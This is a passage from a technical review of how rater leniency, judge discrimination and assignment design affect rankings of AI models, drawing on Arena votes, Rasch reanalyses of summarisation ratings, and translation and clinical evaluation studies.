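For the main experiment, the researchers took 33,000 Arena conversations from April to June 2023 and kept only raters with at least 50 votes. This left 42 raters, 20 AI models and 4,321 votes. They then tested how well each method predicted votes:

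| Method | Mean squared error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.1238 ± 0.0031 | 0.7492 ± 0.0068 |
| m-ELO | 0.1234 ± 0.0029 | 0.7503 ± 0.0066 |
| am-ELO | 0.1208 ± 0.0034 | 0.7581 ± 0.0067 |

AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. The rater parameter gives only a small improvement, about the size of the reported uncertainty. The filter probably limited the improvement, because people who cast 50 votes may be more careful than the thousands who cast one or two.

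The gains were larger when the researchers corrupted some raters' votes. They flipped the winners, changed every vote to a tie, replaced each winner with either a tie or a win for the loser, or mixed these methods, always leaving at least half the raters untouched. Changing every vote to a tie hardly affected any method's ranking. In the other cases, am-ELO's rankings were only about 30% as inconsistent as those of the other methods. Its F1 score for identifying the corrupted raters, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 90%, and up to 95% with a slightly higher cut-off.

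These tests favour am-ELO somewhat. The corruption that Liu and colleagues label "random" never keeps the original winner, so it produces raters who vote against the better answer and can be identified by their negative θ. A bored rater who flips a coin would have a θ near 0 and be harder to distinguish from a sincere rater with weak discrimination.

### The judge-aware framework

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, January 2026) describes a closely related method. It also multiplies the quality gap by a discrimination parameter, γ, but every γ must be positive and their geometric mean must be 1. A contrary judge's γ can therefore fall towards 0, so that its votes are mostly ignored, but it can't become negative, whereas am-ELO would count its votes in reverse. Xu and colleagues justify this constraint by arguing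 that LLM judges rarely behave adversarially and differ mainly in how well they notice small differences.

One experiment combined six weaker LLM judges with two stronger ones. Their estimated γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. With a quality gap of 0.5, the judge with the highest γ would choose the better AI model 85% of the time, and the judge with the lowest would do so 51% of the time. Allowing for these differences raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. But the reference ranking came from applying the same judge-aware method to all the data, so it probably favoured that method. In a more independent check against human votes on Arena conversations, including γ raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996.

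The framework also provides confidence intervals, which am-ELO does not. In simulations with unequal judges, intervals from the plain Bradley-Terry model missed the true scores more often as the data grew, while the judge-aware intervals stayed close to their nominal 95% coverage. The evidence for greater precision on real data is weaker. In a test with 45 AI models and 18 LLM judges, the average interval shrank from 0.211 to 0.185, but the range of scores shrank proportionally more, from 2.21 to 1.84, so the intervals did not get narrower relative to the differences between AI models.

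Neither method can show whether the raters are right. Xu and colleagues explain that γ measures how strongly a judge responds to the fitted ranking, which the judges produced. Qian and colleagues, who divide the quality gap by a judge parameter instead of multiplying, found that judges with higher estimated discrimination tended to agree more with human scores, with a correlation of 0.72 across only eight judges. They warn that the final ranking may still favor longer answers if most judges consistently prefer them.

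### How leniency returns

Leniency cancels only when the rater compares the answers with each other. On Arena, voters can also say that both answers are bad, which requires them to judge each answer against their own standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, represent this standard as a threshold, and the voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it. Suppose two answers deserve a 4 and a 5. A voter with a threshold of 4.5 picks the second answer, and one with a threshold of 5.5 rejects both, although the two voters agree on which is better.

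Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of AI models whose versions did not change. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). The standard for an acceptable answer changed without shifting the relative verdict, as the cancellation argument would predict.

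Leniency may not cancel out when voters can reject both answers, because their thresholds then affect which comparisons remain. Suppose the stronger AI model wins 60% of comparisons on 100 easy questions and 80% on 100 hard ones. A lenient voter who always picks a winner gives it a 70% win rate overall. A severe voter who rejects both answers on half of the hard questions gives it 100 wins out of 150, or 67%. The flat trend on Arena suggests that this effect was small there, but it could be larger on very difficult questions.

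Frick and colleagues include "both bad" votes by imagining a bad AI model with a quality of zero. The probability of a "both bad" vote is 1 / (1 + e^(q_A) + e^(q_B)), where q_A and q_B are the qualities of the two AI models being compared, so better models receive fewer such votes. If the qualities are 1 and 0, the probability is 21%. The equation has no term for the voter, but an analyst could add the voter's leniency, u, to both qualities. A voter with u = 1 would reject both answers 9% of the time, and a voter with u = −1 would do so 42% of the time.

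A thumbs up or down depends more directly on leniency, because there is no second answer to compare. If the log-odds of a thumbs up are the answer's quality q plus the rater's leniency u, an answer of quality 0 gets a thumbs up from 73% of raters with u = 1 and 27% of raters with u = −1. Some training methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learn from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, so they have the same problem. If lenient users mostly ask for poems and severe users mostly ask for code, the labels will make the AI model's poems look better than its code. A reward model that learns from pairs avoids this as long as one rater judged both answers to the same prompt.

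An analyst can sometimes convert single labels from the same rater into pairwise comparisons. Suppose a rater separately gives a thumbs up or down to an answer from model A, with quality 1, and an answer from model B, with quality 0. The analyst keeps only the cases with exactly one thumbs up. Under the log-odds equation above, and with independent errors, A gets that thumbs up 73% of the time whether the rater's leniency is +1 or −1, which matches the Bradley-Terry probability for a quality gap of 1. However, the analyst discards every case in which both answers got the same label, which is 68% of the lenient rater's cases and half of the severe rater's.

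### Comparisons give only relative quality

The subtraction that removes leniency also removes any information about absolute quality. Adding 3 to the quality of every AI model would not change any Bradley-Terry probability. Comparisons can show that A is better than B, but not that either is good enough to release. They can place all the AI models on one scale only if a chain of comparisons links every model to the others.

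Ratings can supply the missing reference point. Katoch and colleagues fit comparisons and ratings together, with one quality value for each AI model, and the ratings roughly locate the AI models on the scale. But ratings also depend on the raters' leniency, so the rating half of the statistical model needs a severity term for each rater.

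## When can the data separate a lenient rater from a good model?

An additive statistical model with a leniency term for each rater can separate rater leniency from AI model quality only if the scale has an origin, every rater is comparable with every other, and outputs are assigned to raters in a way unrelated to leniency and quality. Software often returns plausible estimates even when one of these conditions fails, so the analyst has to check them separately.

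### The scale needs an origin

Suppose Ana and Ben both give AI model A a 6 and AI model B a 5. A may deserve a 6 and B a 5, with neither rater being lenient. Or A may deserve a 5 and B a 4, with both raters being lenient by 1 point. Both explanations fit every score. In general, adding a constant to every rater's leniency and subtracting it from every AI model's quality leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Leniency shared by the whole pool therefore can't be detected from the pool's scores, however many there are, but it doesn't change the ranking of the models.

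Analysts fix the levels by convention, setting either the average leniency or one rater's leniency to zero. Only an outside reference, such as outputs whose correct scores a trusted panel has already determined, can show whether the raters as a group are lenient.

The same problem can arise between other terms in the equation. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to add a term for each AI model to their analysis of machine-written summaries, but could not estimate it because of identification problems. A likely reason is that every summary already had its own quality term, so raising an AI model's term and lowering the terms of all its summaries by the same amount would leave the predicted ratings unchanged. They instead fitted each AI model's summaries separately. Each fit needs its own zero point, so comparing AI models across fits requires a further assumption, such as that raters were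 equally severe on average towards each one.

A multiple-membership model cannot detect leniency that all contributors share when the weights on each label sum to 1. If every contributor instead gets a weight of 1, adding 1 point to everyone's leniency raises a solo label by 1 and a two-person label by 2, and no change in quality can offset both. It then seems possible to estimate the shared leniency from the data, but the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the leniencies of two people who produce a label together should be summed.

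### Every rater must be comparable with every other

The ratings form a network with a point for each rater and each output, and a line from each rater to every output they scored. The design is connected if a path links every point to every other.

Suppose Ana and Ben score only AI models A and B, and always give a 6. Chloe and Dev score only C and D, and always give a 4. A and B may be better by 2 points, Ana and Ben may be more lenient by 2 points, or the gap may be any mix of the two. *Discordance Minimization-based Imputation Algorithms for Missing Values in Rating Data* (2023) proves a version of this for filling in missing ratings, showing that its method cannot estimate a rating that would cross between separate parts of the network.

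With fixed effects, the problem is usually visible because the software drops a term or reports an error. Random effects give no such warning. They assume that both pairs of raters are equally lenient on average, so the analysis attributes the whole 2-point difference to the AI models. *Controlling for individual heterogeneity in longitudinal models, with applications to student achievement* (Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2007) describes the same failure in schools. There, the analyst wants to estimate the effects of teachers, but a pupil's ability affects all of that pupil's test scores, much as a rater's leniency affects all of that rater's scores. If two school districts never exchange pupils, random effects cannot remove a difference in average ability between them.

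If Chloe also scores one of A's outputs, the design is connected, but only through that one score. With a typical error of 1 point, the comparison between the two groups has a standard error of more than 1 point. Collecting more scores per output doesn't help if they all come from the same group. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that a group of raters whose outputs nobody else scores is weakly linked to the rest, even when each output has several ratings.

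Whether two raters are linked also depends on whether each output or each system has its own quality term. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected scores from professional translators. For English–German, they rotated seven raters through overlapping groups of three, so a chain of shared outputs connected all the raters. For English–Chinese, two groups of three had no outputs in common, so the groups are disconnected if each translation has its own quality term. But both groups scored all 13 translation systems, so an analyst who gives each system a single quality term can compare the two groups, assuming their documents were equally hard to translate.

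Comparison data must also be connected. Suppose a judge compares items 1, 2 and 3 with each other and items 4, 5 and 6 with each other, but never compares items across the two sets. Raising the judge's scores equally within the first set and lowering them equally within the second would not change the likelihood of any choice. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) therefore requires that all the judges' comparisons, taken together, form one connected network.

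Joint labels can make it impossible to separate raters' leniencies, even in a connected design. If Ana and Ben produce all their labels together, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the data determine only the weighted sum of their leniencies. Raising Ana's leniency by 2 points and lowering Ben's by 3 leaves that sum unchanged, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. Estimates of teacher effects have the same problem when classes stay together from year to year. Rothstein (2008), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, had to exclude a few schools where pupils moved between classes too little for him to separate the effects of one year's teachers from those of the next. For raters, the remedy is to collect some solo labels or change the pairs.

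### Assignment must be unrelated to leniency and quality

Random effects assume that a rater's leniency is unrelated to which AI models they score. This assumption failed for the two raters who scored A and B in unequal proportions, so shrinkage removed only part of the false gap.

Suppose first that the analyst knows the quality of every output, so each score gives a noisy reading of the rater's leniency. Lockwood and McCaffrey give a formula that, applied to raters, yields the share of leniency recovered from n scores, and it reduces to the earlier n/(n + 1) when the two variances are equal:

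share recovered = nρ / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

Here ρ is the rater variance divided by the sum of the rater and error variances. With a rater variance of 0.25 and an error variance of 1, ρ is 0.2. With five scores, the estimate recovers 1/1.8 = 56% of a rater's leniency, and with fifty it recovers 10/10.8 = 93%. A rater who is lenient by 0.5 points would get a leniency estimate of 0.28 after five scores, and the other 0.22 can end up in the estimated quality of the AI models they scored.

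In practice, the quality is unknown and the same scores have to determine both. Suppose half of a large pool has a leniency of +0.5 and half has −0.5, which gives the same rater variance of 0.25. Lenient raters give 80% of their scores to A and 20% to B, and severe raters do the reverse. Leaving random error aside, and using the correct variances, the methods give these estimates of A's lead over B:

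| Method | A and B are equal | A is better by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Raw means | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Random effects, 5 scores per rater | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Random effects, 50 scores per rater | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Fixed effects | 0 | 1 |
| Random effects with rater averages as a covariate | 0 | 1 |
| Subtracting each rater's mean score | 0 | 0.64 |

With five scores per rater, random effects leave more than half of the false gap. The estimate combines the difference between A and B within each rater's scores with the difference between raters who mostly scored A and raters who mostly scored B. Leniency cancels out of the within-rater difference but not the between-rater difference, which gets less weight as each rater gives more scores. Recruiting more raters with five scores each would leave the error at 0.33.

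Lockwood and McCaffrey call this partial correction "bias compression". In one of their simulations, 1,000 pupils had between 3 and 20 scores each, and more able pupils were more likely to receive a teaching programme. More scores per pupil reduced the bias only when pupils moved in and out of the programme. A rater who scores only one AI model poses the same problem as a pupil whose treatment never changes. If the lenient raters in the example scored only A and the severe raters only B, random effects would leave a false gap of a full point even after thousands of scores.

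Assignment can also depend on the quality of individual outputs, which is a problem for fixed effects too. Suppose no rater is lenient or severe, good outputs deserve a 5 and poor outputs deserve a 3. An automatic filter sends good outputs to junior raters and poor ones to senior raters. If 10% of A's outputs and 40% of B's are poor, their true averages are 4.8 and 4.2. The junior raters give both AI models a 5 and the senior raters give both a 3, so a comparison within raters finds no difference. Fixed effects would treat the senior raters as 2 points more severe than the junior ones and miss A's real lead of 0.6, which the raw means show correctly.

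### Rater effects and rater averages

When lenient raters score more of one AI model's responses, fixed rater effects are the most direct statistical remedy. They use only the differences within each rater's scores, so a rater who scored a single AI model contributes nothing to the ranking. They are also less precise. In the example with five scores per rater, the sampling variance of A's lead is 25% larger than under random effects with random assignment.

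An analyst can keep random effects and get the same protection by adding each rater's average exposure to each AI model as a covariate. In the example, the covariate is the share of the rater's scores that went to model A, which is 0.8 for lenient raters and 0.2 for severe ones. The shares differ by 0.6 and leniency differs by 1 point, so the coefficient is 1/0.6 = 1.67, and the covariate accounts for the whole difference in leniency between the two groups. The random effects then describe only the leniency unrelated to assignment. Economists call this correlated random effects. For a joint label, the covariate is the weighted average of the contributors' shares.

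Neither method sets a zero point, connects a disconnected design, or corrects for a filter that sends poor outputs to particular raters. Fixing those problems requires changing how the scores are collected.

### Random and balanced assignment

Random assignment makes a rater's leniency unrelated, on average, to which AI model they rate, and it prevents a filter from affecting who sees the poor outputs. In a small study, however, one AI model can still get more of the lenient raters by chance unless the assignment is balanced.

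Riley and colleagues tested ways of allocating translations to raters by repeatedly drawing simulated studies from their translation ratings and counting how often every statistically significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in another. For English–German, giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled this rate compared with allocating each translation separately. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though generally less. This design balances a rater's general leniency across systems, but not the rater's reaction to a particular document.

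With a fixed budget, Riley and colleagues also found that scoring each translation once gave more stable rankings than scoring half as many documents twice. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters. The advice differs because the designs serve different purposes. If every rater scores every AI model, leniency cancels when the models are compared within each rater's scores, so ranking them doesn't require double scoring. Double scoring is more useful when the raters change between batches, or when the developer wants to check the raters themselves.

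### Anchor outputs

Sometimes no rater can score every AI model's outputs. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares translation quality across 14 languages, but an evaluator who reads Zulu usually cannot judge Hindi. All the evaluators knew English, so each also scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair contained a machine translation into English and a human reference translation, and earlier evaluators had agreed on the pair's score.

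These anchor outputs connect the evaluators, and the agreed scores provide a reference point for measuring leniency. Licht and colleagues give an example: if the agreed average is 3.0 and an evaluator's average is 3.2, they subtract 0.2 from all of that evaluator's other scores. In the study, they made one such adjustment for each language. Before the adjustment, translation from Hindi had the highest average score, 4.94 out of 5, and translation from Portuguese was fifth with 4.61. After it, Portuguese had 4.65 and Hindi 4.64, which was closer to what the researchers expected because their system had far more Portuguese training data. The correlation with automatic quality scores also rose, from 0.797 to 0.854. Both checks are indirect because nobody knows the true ranking across languages.

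Anchors work only if raters apply the same standard to them as to everything else. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two English sentences is a different task from comparing a translation with its foreign source. They also tried the human translations in each language as anchors, which keeps the task the same but assumes that the translators were equally good in every language. These anchors raised the correlation slightly less, to 0.834.

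A rater also needs to score enough anchors. If the typical error in a score is 1 point, the estimate of a rater's leniency has a standard error of 0.2 points with 25 anchors and about 0.03 with 1,000. Subtracting an estimate based on a few anchors could add more error than it removes. Having a rater score the same anchors again later can also show whether their standards have drifted.

### Standardising each rater's scores

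A simpler correction is to convert each rater's scores to z-scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This also corrects for raters who use a narrow part of the scale. But it assumes that the outputs each rater saw were similar in average quality and in how much their quality varied. If one rater received better outputs, standardising removes the difference as if it were leniency.

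Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, illustrates this with sets of four scores. A raw score of 50 has a z-score of 0 in the set (25, 50, 50, 75), 0.39 in the set (0, 25, 50, 75), and −0.39 in the set (25, 50, 75, 100).

The error can reorder AI models even when the raters are equally lenient. Suppose AI models A, B and M all deserve a 5, a weak one deserves a 2 and a strong one deserves an 8. Ana scores A, M and the weak one, and Ben scores B, M and the strong one. Both give each AI model the score it deserves. Ana's mean is 4 and Ben's is 6, so A gets a z-score of +0.71 and B gets −0.71. An additive statistical model would avoid this mistake, because Ana and Ben both gave M a 5 and so appear equally lenient.

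Standardising also distorts the results when raters do differ in leniency. In the earlier table, subtracting each rater's mean removes the false gap but shrinks a true gap of 1 point to 0.64. The lenient raters mostly scored A, so their means are high partly because A is better, and subtracting those means removes part of A's real advantage.

Knowles tested rankings from WMT, an annual machine translation competition that ranks systems by z-scores. She removed the scores of human translations, recalculated the z-scores and checked whether the groups of significantly different systems changed. The groups changed in only 1 of 21 rankings in which almost every rating task covered all the systems, but in 12 of 25 rankings based on whole documents, where a task often covered only some of the systems. In the 2020 English–German ranking, she lowered only the human translations' raw scores, by different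 amounts. Depending on the amount, the system AFRL was significantly better than PROMT_NMT, significantly worse, or not significantly different.

Riley and colleagues, however, found that z-scores made rankings more stable, especially when the allocation was unbalanced. Their simulations assigned systems' translations to raters at random, so differences between raters' mean scores mostly reflected the raters. In Knowles's cases, raters saw noticeably different mixtures of systems. Z-scores are therefore reasonable after random or balanced assignment, but they cannot correct for an assignment that favours some AI models.

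Raw and standardised scores can also rank different systems first. In the multimodal test in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), Lan-Bridge came first on raw scores and PROMT on standardised scores. We cannot tell from this difference alone which ranking is right. The human reference translation came last in both the multimodal and text-only tests, which may point to a problem shared by the raters that standardising could not remove.

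### Testing assignment with later raters

Rothstein devised a test for bias in how pupils are assigned to teachers. A teacher cannot affect what pupils learned the year before, so if pupils' future teachers predict their past progress, schools must be assigning pupils in a way related to that progress.

Rothstein applied the test to pupils in North Carolina who were in fifth grade in 2000–2001. In a common statistical model of teacher effects, fifth-grade teachers' estimated effects on pupils' progress during fifth grade had a standard deviation of 0.15 in mathematics and 0.11 in reading, measured in standard deviations of the test scores. Their estimated effects on progress during fourth grade, before they had taught those pupils, had a standard deviation of 0.08 in each subject. Controlling for the fourth-grade teachers did not remove these impossible effects.

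They matter because pupils who progressed unusually fast one year tended to progress more slowly the next. A teacher who received many of these pupils would look worse than one whose pupils had just had a slow year.

For ratings, the equivalent rule is that a later rater's identity should not predict earlier scores of the same output. An analyst can test this on outputs that two people scored in turn:

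1. Model the first scores using the AI model, the first rater and any other known influences, such as the topic.
2. Add a term for each second rater, who had no part in the first scores.
3. Shuffle the second raters' names many times among outputs with the same AI model, first rater and other known influences, and check whether the real names predict the first scores better than the shuffled ones do.

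Suppose a quality-control rule sends outputs with a first score below 4 to Ben for a second score, and the rest to Chloe. Assignment to Ben will then predict a low first score, even though he had not seen the output when it received that score. If we analyze only the second scores, Ben will probably look severe because he received worse outputs. If we analyze the change between the two scores, he could look lenient. For example, if an output deserves a 5 but got a 3 by bad luck, and Ben gives it a 5, he appears to have added 2 points.

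The first score must be on record before anyone chooses the second rater, and no reviewer may have overwritten it. The pairs of raters must also vary. If Ben only ever follows Ana, and nobody else follows her, the analyst cannot separate his apparent effect on the first scores from Ana's leniency. When outputs have only one human score, the analyst can instead check whether the rater's identity predicts something measured before assignment, such as answer length.

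Data that fail this test can still be useful. Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Does Student Sorting Invalidate Value-Added Models of Teacher Effectiveness?*, repeated Rothstein's test in San Diego and also found that future teachers predicted past progress. But when they used a more detailed statistical model and included only teachers with several classes, they found no evidence of bias from sorting pupils. Unusual classes can average out over the years. Likewise, more rounds of rating could help if the routing varies, but not if Ben always receives the low-scoring outputs. In that case, the analyst should model both scores jointly, with a term for each output. This accounts for the routing if it depended only on the first scores and the statistical model is otherwise sound.

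Passing Rothstein's test is weaker evidence, because the test detects only sorting visible in past results. Suppose the first raters miss subtle medical errors in some answers, and a developer then sends those answers to doctors. The first scores would look normal, so the test would detect no sorting, but the doctors would seem severe for giving the answers the low scores they deserved.

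## How large are rater effects in ratings of AI output, and do corrections change the ranking?

Raters of AI output often differ in leniency by more than the leading AI models differ in quality. These differences can leave the ranking unchanged if every rater scores every AI model equally often. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that correcting human ratings with the many-facet Rasch model changed the ranking of summarisation systems, but the new ranking is less certain than it appears.

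### The many-facet Rasch model

A facet is one kind of influence on a score, such as the output, the criterion or the rater. The many-facet Rasch model measures every facet in log-odds, so raising a rater's severity by 1 has the same effect on a score as lowering the output's quality by 1 or making the criterion harder by 1.

Suppose a scale has three categories, with step heights of −1 and +1, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. A rater of severity 0 scores an output of quality 1. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, and the log-odds of a 3 over a 2 are 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. The chances of a 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 6%, 47% and 47%, and the expected score is about 2.4. If the rater had a severity of 1 instead, the chances would be 21%, 58% and 21%, and the expected score would be 2.0.

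The same difference in severity matters much less for an outstanding output. If its quality is 4, the expected score falls only from 2.95 to 2.88, because both raters nearly always give it a 3. In the plain additive equation, by contrast, a severe rater lowers every output's score by the same amount.

With only two categories there is a single step, and the Rasch equation becomes a logistic regression with crossed terms for outputs and raters. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression of this kind, in which each clinician's leniency raises or lowers the log-odds of marking a behaviour as present. It treats these leniencies as random draws, as in other mixed-effects models, whereas Rasch analysts more often estimate a fixed severity for each rater. Apart from that choice and the opposite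 signs of leniency and severity, the two models have the same structure.

### Two systems overtake T5

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for its research on training summarisers with human feedback. The rated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles came from 19 sources, including people, a rule that copied the article's first three sentences, and AI systems trained in various ways. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, producing 6,312 ratings.

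The researchers measured agreement on the 371 summaries that at least two people had rated, using quadratic weighted kappa. This is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it weights a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because most raters gave so many 7s that they would often agree by chance. Pairs of raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance.

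Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale much more than the others.

T5, an 11-billion-parameter system, had the highest raw average among the AI systems. A system trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of article came second, and a 6.7-billion-parameter system trained with human feedback came third. Under the many-facet Rasch model, that third system and a smaller one, also trained with human feedback, ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the 6.7-billion-parameter system's low raw score to severe and central raters, particularly rater 10.

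### Is the new order secure?

The study's design gives one reason for doubt. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they saw, so each contributed about the same share of every system's scores. A severe rater should then have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, and correcting for severity should have changed the ranking very little.

Part of the change in ranking came from the switch to a log-odds scale. The researchers also fitted a Rasch-type model with no rater terms, and it already moved the 6.7-billion-parameter system from third place to second. Averages of log-odds can rank systems differently from averages of scores even if every rater is identical. In the three-category example, suppose all of system X's outputs have a quality of 1, while half of Y's have a quality of 4 and half have −1.6. X leads on expected scores, by 2.41 to 2.17, but Y leads on average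 quality, by 1.2 to 1. The top category limits how much Y's best outputs can raise its average score, whereas the log-odds average counts their quality in full, which may or may not be what a developer wants.

A more serious problem is that the researchers fitted a separate model to each system, so the quality estimates don't automatically share a zero. Suppose X and Y both have a true quality of 1. Ana (severity −0.5) and Ben (+0.5) score X. Ana, Ben and Chloe (+1.5) score Y equally often. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, X's estimated quality is 1 and Y's is 0.5. Y's fit accounts for how severe Chloe is relative to Ana and Ben, but including her still lowers Y's estimate.

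Using the raters' average severity as a common zero assumes that this average was the same for every system, but individual raters' estimated severity varied noticeably between systems. Each fit also re-estimated every rater's step heights, so both the zero and the spacing of the scale could change between systems. If the 6,312 ratings were spread evenly, each combination of rater and system would have only about 22 from which to estimate the six steps of a seven-point scale.

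Sachdeva and Boudol had a similar problem when they compared a scale fitted to human ratings with one fitted to LLM ratings. They shifted one scale by a constant so that one survey question had the same difficulty on both. Aligning nineteen separate fits this way would take eighteen constants.

Fitting one model to all the ratings would be safer. The model could give each system its own average quality and treat its summaries as random draws around that average. The system averages can then be estimated, because the summaries' departures from their system's average have a mean of zero and cannot offset a shift in that average. Until someone does this and reports how uncertain the differences between systems are, we can't tell whether the two systems should rank above T5. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept.

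### Rasch studies of human and LLM raters

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, also applied the many-facet Rasch model to news summaries. They used SummEval, which has 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored them from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers had 17 LLM judges, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, score the same summaries, and fitted the model separately to the human and LLM ratings.

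After correction for severity, the rank correlation between the human and LLM estimates of the summaries' quality was only 0.37. Using only the seven largest LLM judges raised it to 0.41. Also limiting the human raters to experts raised it to 0.69, so the choice of human raters mattered more than the size of the LLMs. Fitting the human and LLM ratings separately does much less harm here than in a ranking of systems, because adding a constant to all the LLM estimates would not change the correlation.

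The LLM panel distinguished the summaries more consistently than the human panel, with a reliability of 0.95 compared with 0.86. But raters can measure something precisely without measuring what the experts had in mind. Even after the correction, ratings typically differed from the statistical model's predictions by about 0.9 points for people and 0.8 for LLMs, which is large on a five-point scale.

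The hate-speech study by Sachdeva and Boudol tests LLMs as raters of comments written by people, so it does not measure the quality of AI output. It uses 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labelled by answering ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. The researchers fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human data, then estimated the severity of nine LLMs from 70 comments that had each been labelled by more than 200 people.

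In this study, severity means reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B had −0.76. That difference of 0.58 makes GPT-OSS's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers about 1.8 times as high as GPT-5.4's. Reversing the order of the questions changed GPT-OSS's odds by almost the same factor, 1.84. An LLM's severity therefore depends on both the LLM and the prompt, so a developer who rewrites the prompt should estimate it again.

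People and LLMs agreed much more on how to rank the hate-speech comments than on how to rank the news summaries. Scores fitted to only the LLM ratings of 5,990 comments had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human scores. The comments ranged from supportive remarks to calls for mass killing, while the summaries were probably much closer in quality. The LLMs in the hate-speech study were also generally more capable.

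### Variance shares

Judd and colleagues studied how one AI model, OLMo-2-32b, responds to signs of suicide risk. Forty-three clinicians and trainees wrote messages as fictional clients, based on 35 set statements, and recorded whether each of 829 replies showed certain behaviours. For whether a reply explicitly acknowledged the risk, the variance was 1.99 between clinicians and 0.05 between statements, in squared log-odds. If we also count the logistic distribution's error variance of about 3.29, clinicians account for 37% of the variance that the known risk factors and conversation length leave unexplained. For whether a reply referred the client to a specific resource, such as a crisis line, clinicians account for 14%.

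A variance of 1.99 is a standard deviation of 1.41. For a message expressing hopelessness at an average point in the conversation, a typical clinician would have a 64% chance of recording that the AI model acknowledged the risk. That chance would be 88% for a clinician one standard deviation more lenient and 30% for one equally strict. But leniency may explain only part of this difference. Each clinician wrote their own messages and judged only the replies to those messages, so some may have received better replies. Judd and colleagues also warn that clinicians' reactions to particular statements could inflate the estimate. Having several clinicians judge the same replies would help separate these explanations.

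*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) avoids this problem because seven LLMs scored the same calls. On average across the qualities they measured, differences between the calls accounted for only 34.4% of the variance in scores. The rest came from differences in the LLMs' general leniency, their reactions to particular calls, and noise. Sentiment was an exception, with differences between calls accounting for 74% of the variance. In Sunkavalli's audit of LLM essay graders, differences between essays on the same topic accounted for more than half of the variance.

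In a machine translation study, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100, and some translations appeared twice. When translators saw one translation at a time, two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 20.0 points on average. When the same translator scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by 9.7 points. If both kinds of difference follow a bell curve centred on zero, a translator's own inconsistency explains about a quarter of the variance in the differences between two translators. The rest reflects leniency and disagreements about particular translations.

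Scoring three translations side by side reduced the disagreement somewhat. The average difference between the scores two translators gave fell to 17.0 points, and the average time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54.

### Do rankings change when the raters change?

Average scores can be stable even when individual scores are not. In the translation ratings of Riley and colleagues, two raters' rankings of the systems on a single document had an average Kendall's τ of 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Ignoring ties, the raters therefore put 70% and 65% of system pairs in the same order. Over all the documents they had both rated, τ rose to 0.69 and 0.85, or about 85% and 93% of pairs, because reactions to particular documents partly average out.

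In Riley and colleagues' simulations, standardising each rater's scores helped only modestly when raters had equal workloads and scored every system's translation of each document they were assigned. In the larger English–German studies with this balanced design, it hardly helped. Standardising helped more when the assignment was unbalanced, but English–German studies with very unequal workloads were still less stable after standardising than balanced ones without it, so a good assignment can improve stability more than a later adjustment.

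Whether the ranking changes also depends on the gaps between systems. Zouhar and colleagues ranked nine translation systems and a human translator using four versions of their procedure, which showed raters one, two, three or four translations at once. The weakest system, Laniqo, came last every time, by between 4 and 8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb were never more than 0.8 points apart, and Algharb overtook Gemini when raters saw two translations at once. The human translator ranked fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four.

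Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested what happens when an entire group of raters is replaced. The MultiPref data set has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models, each voted on by two crowd workers and two experts. In the 2,885 comparisons on which each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But the overall ranking of the models was the same whichever group supplied the votes.

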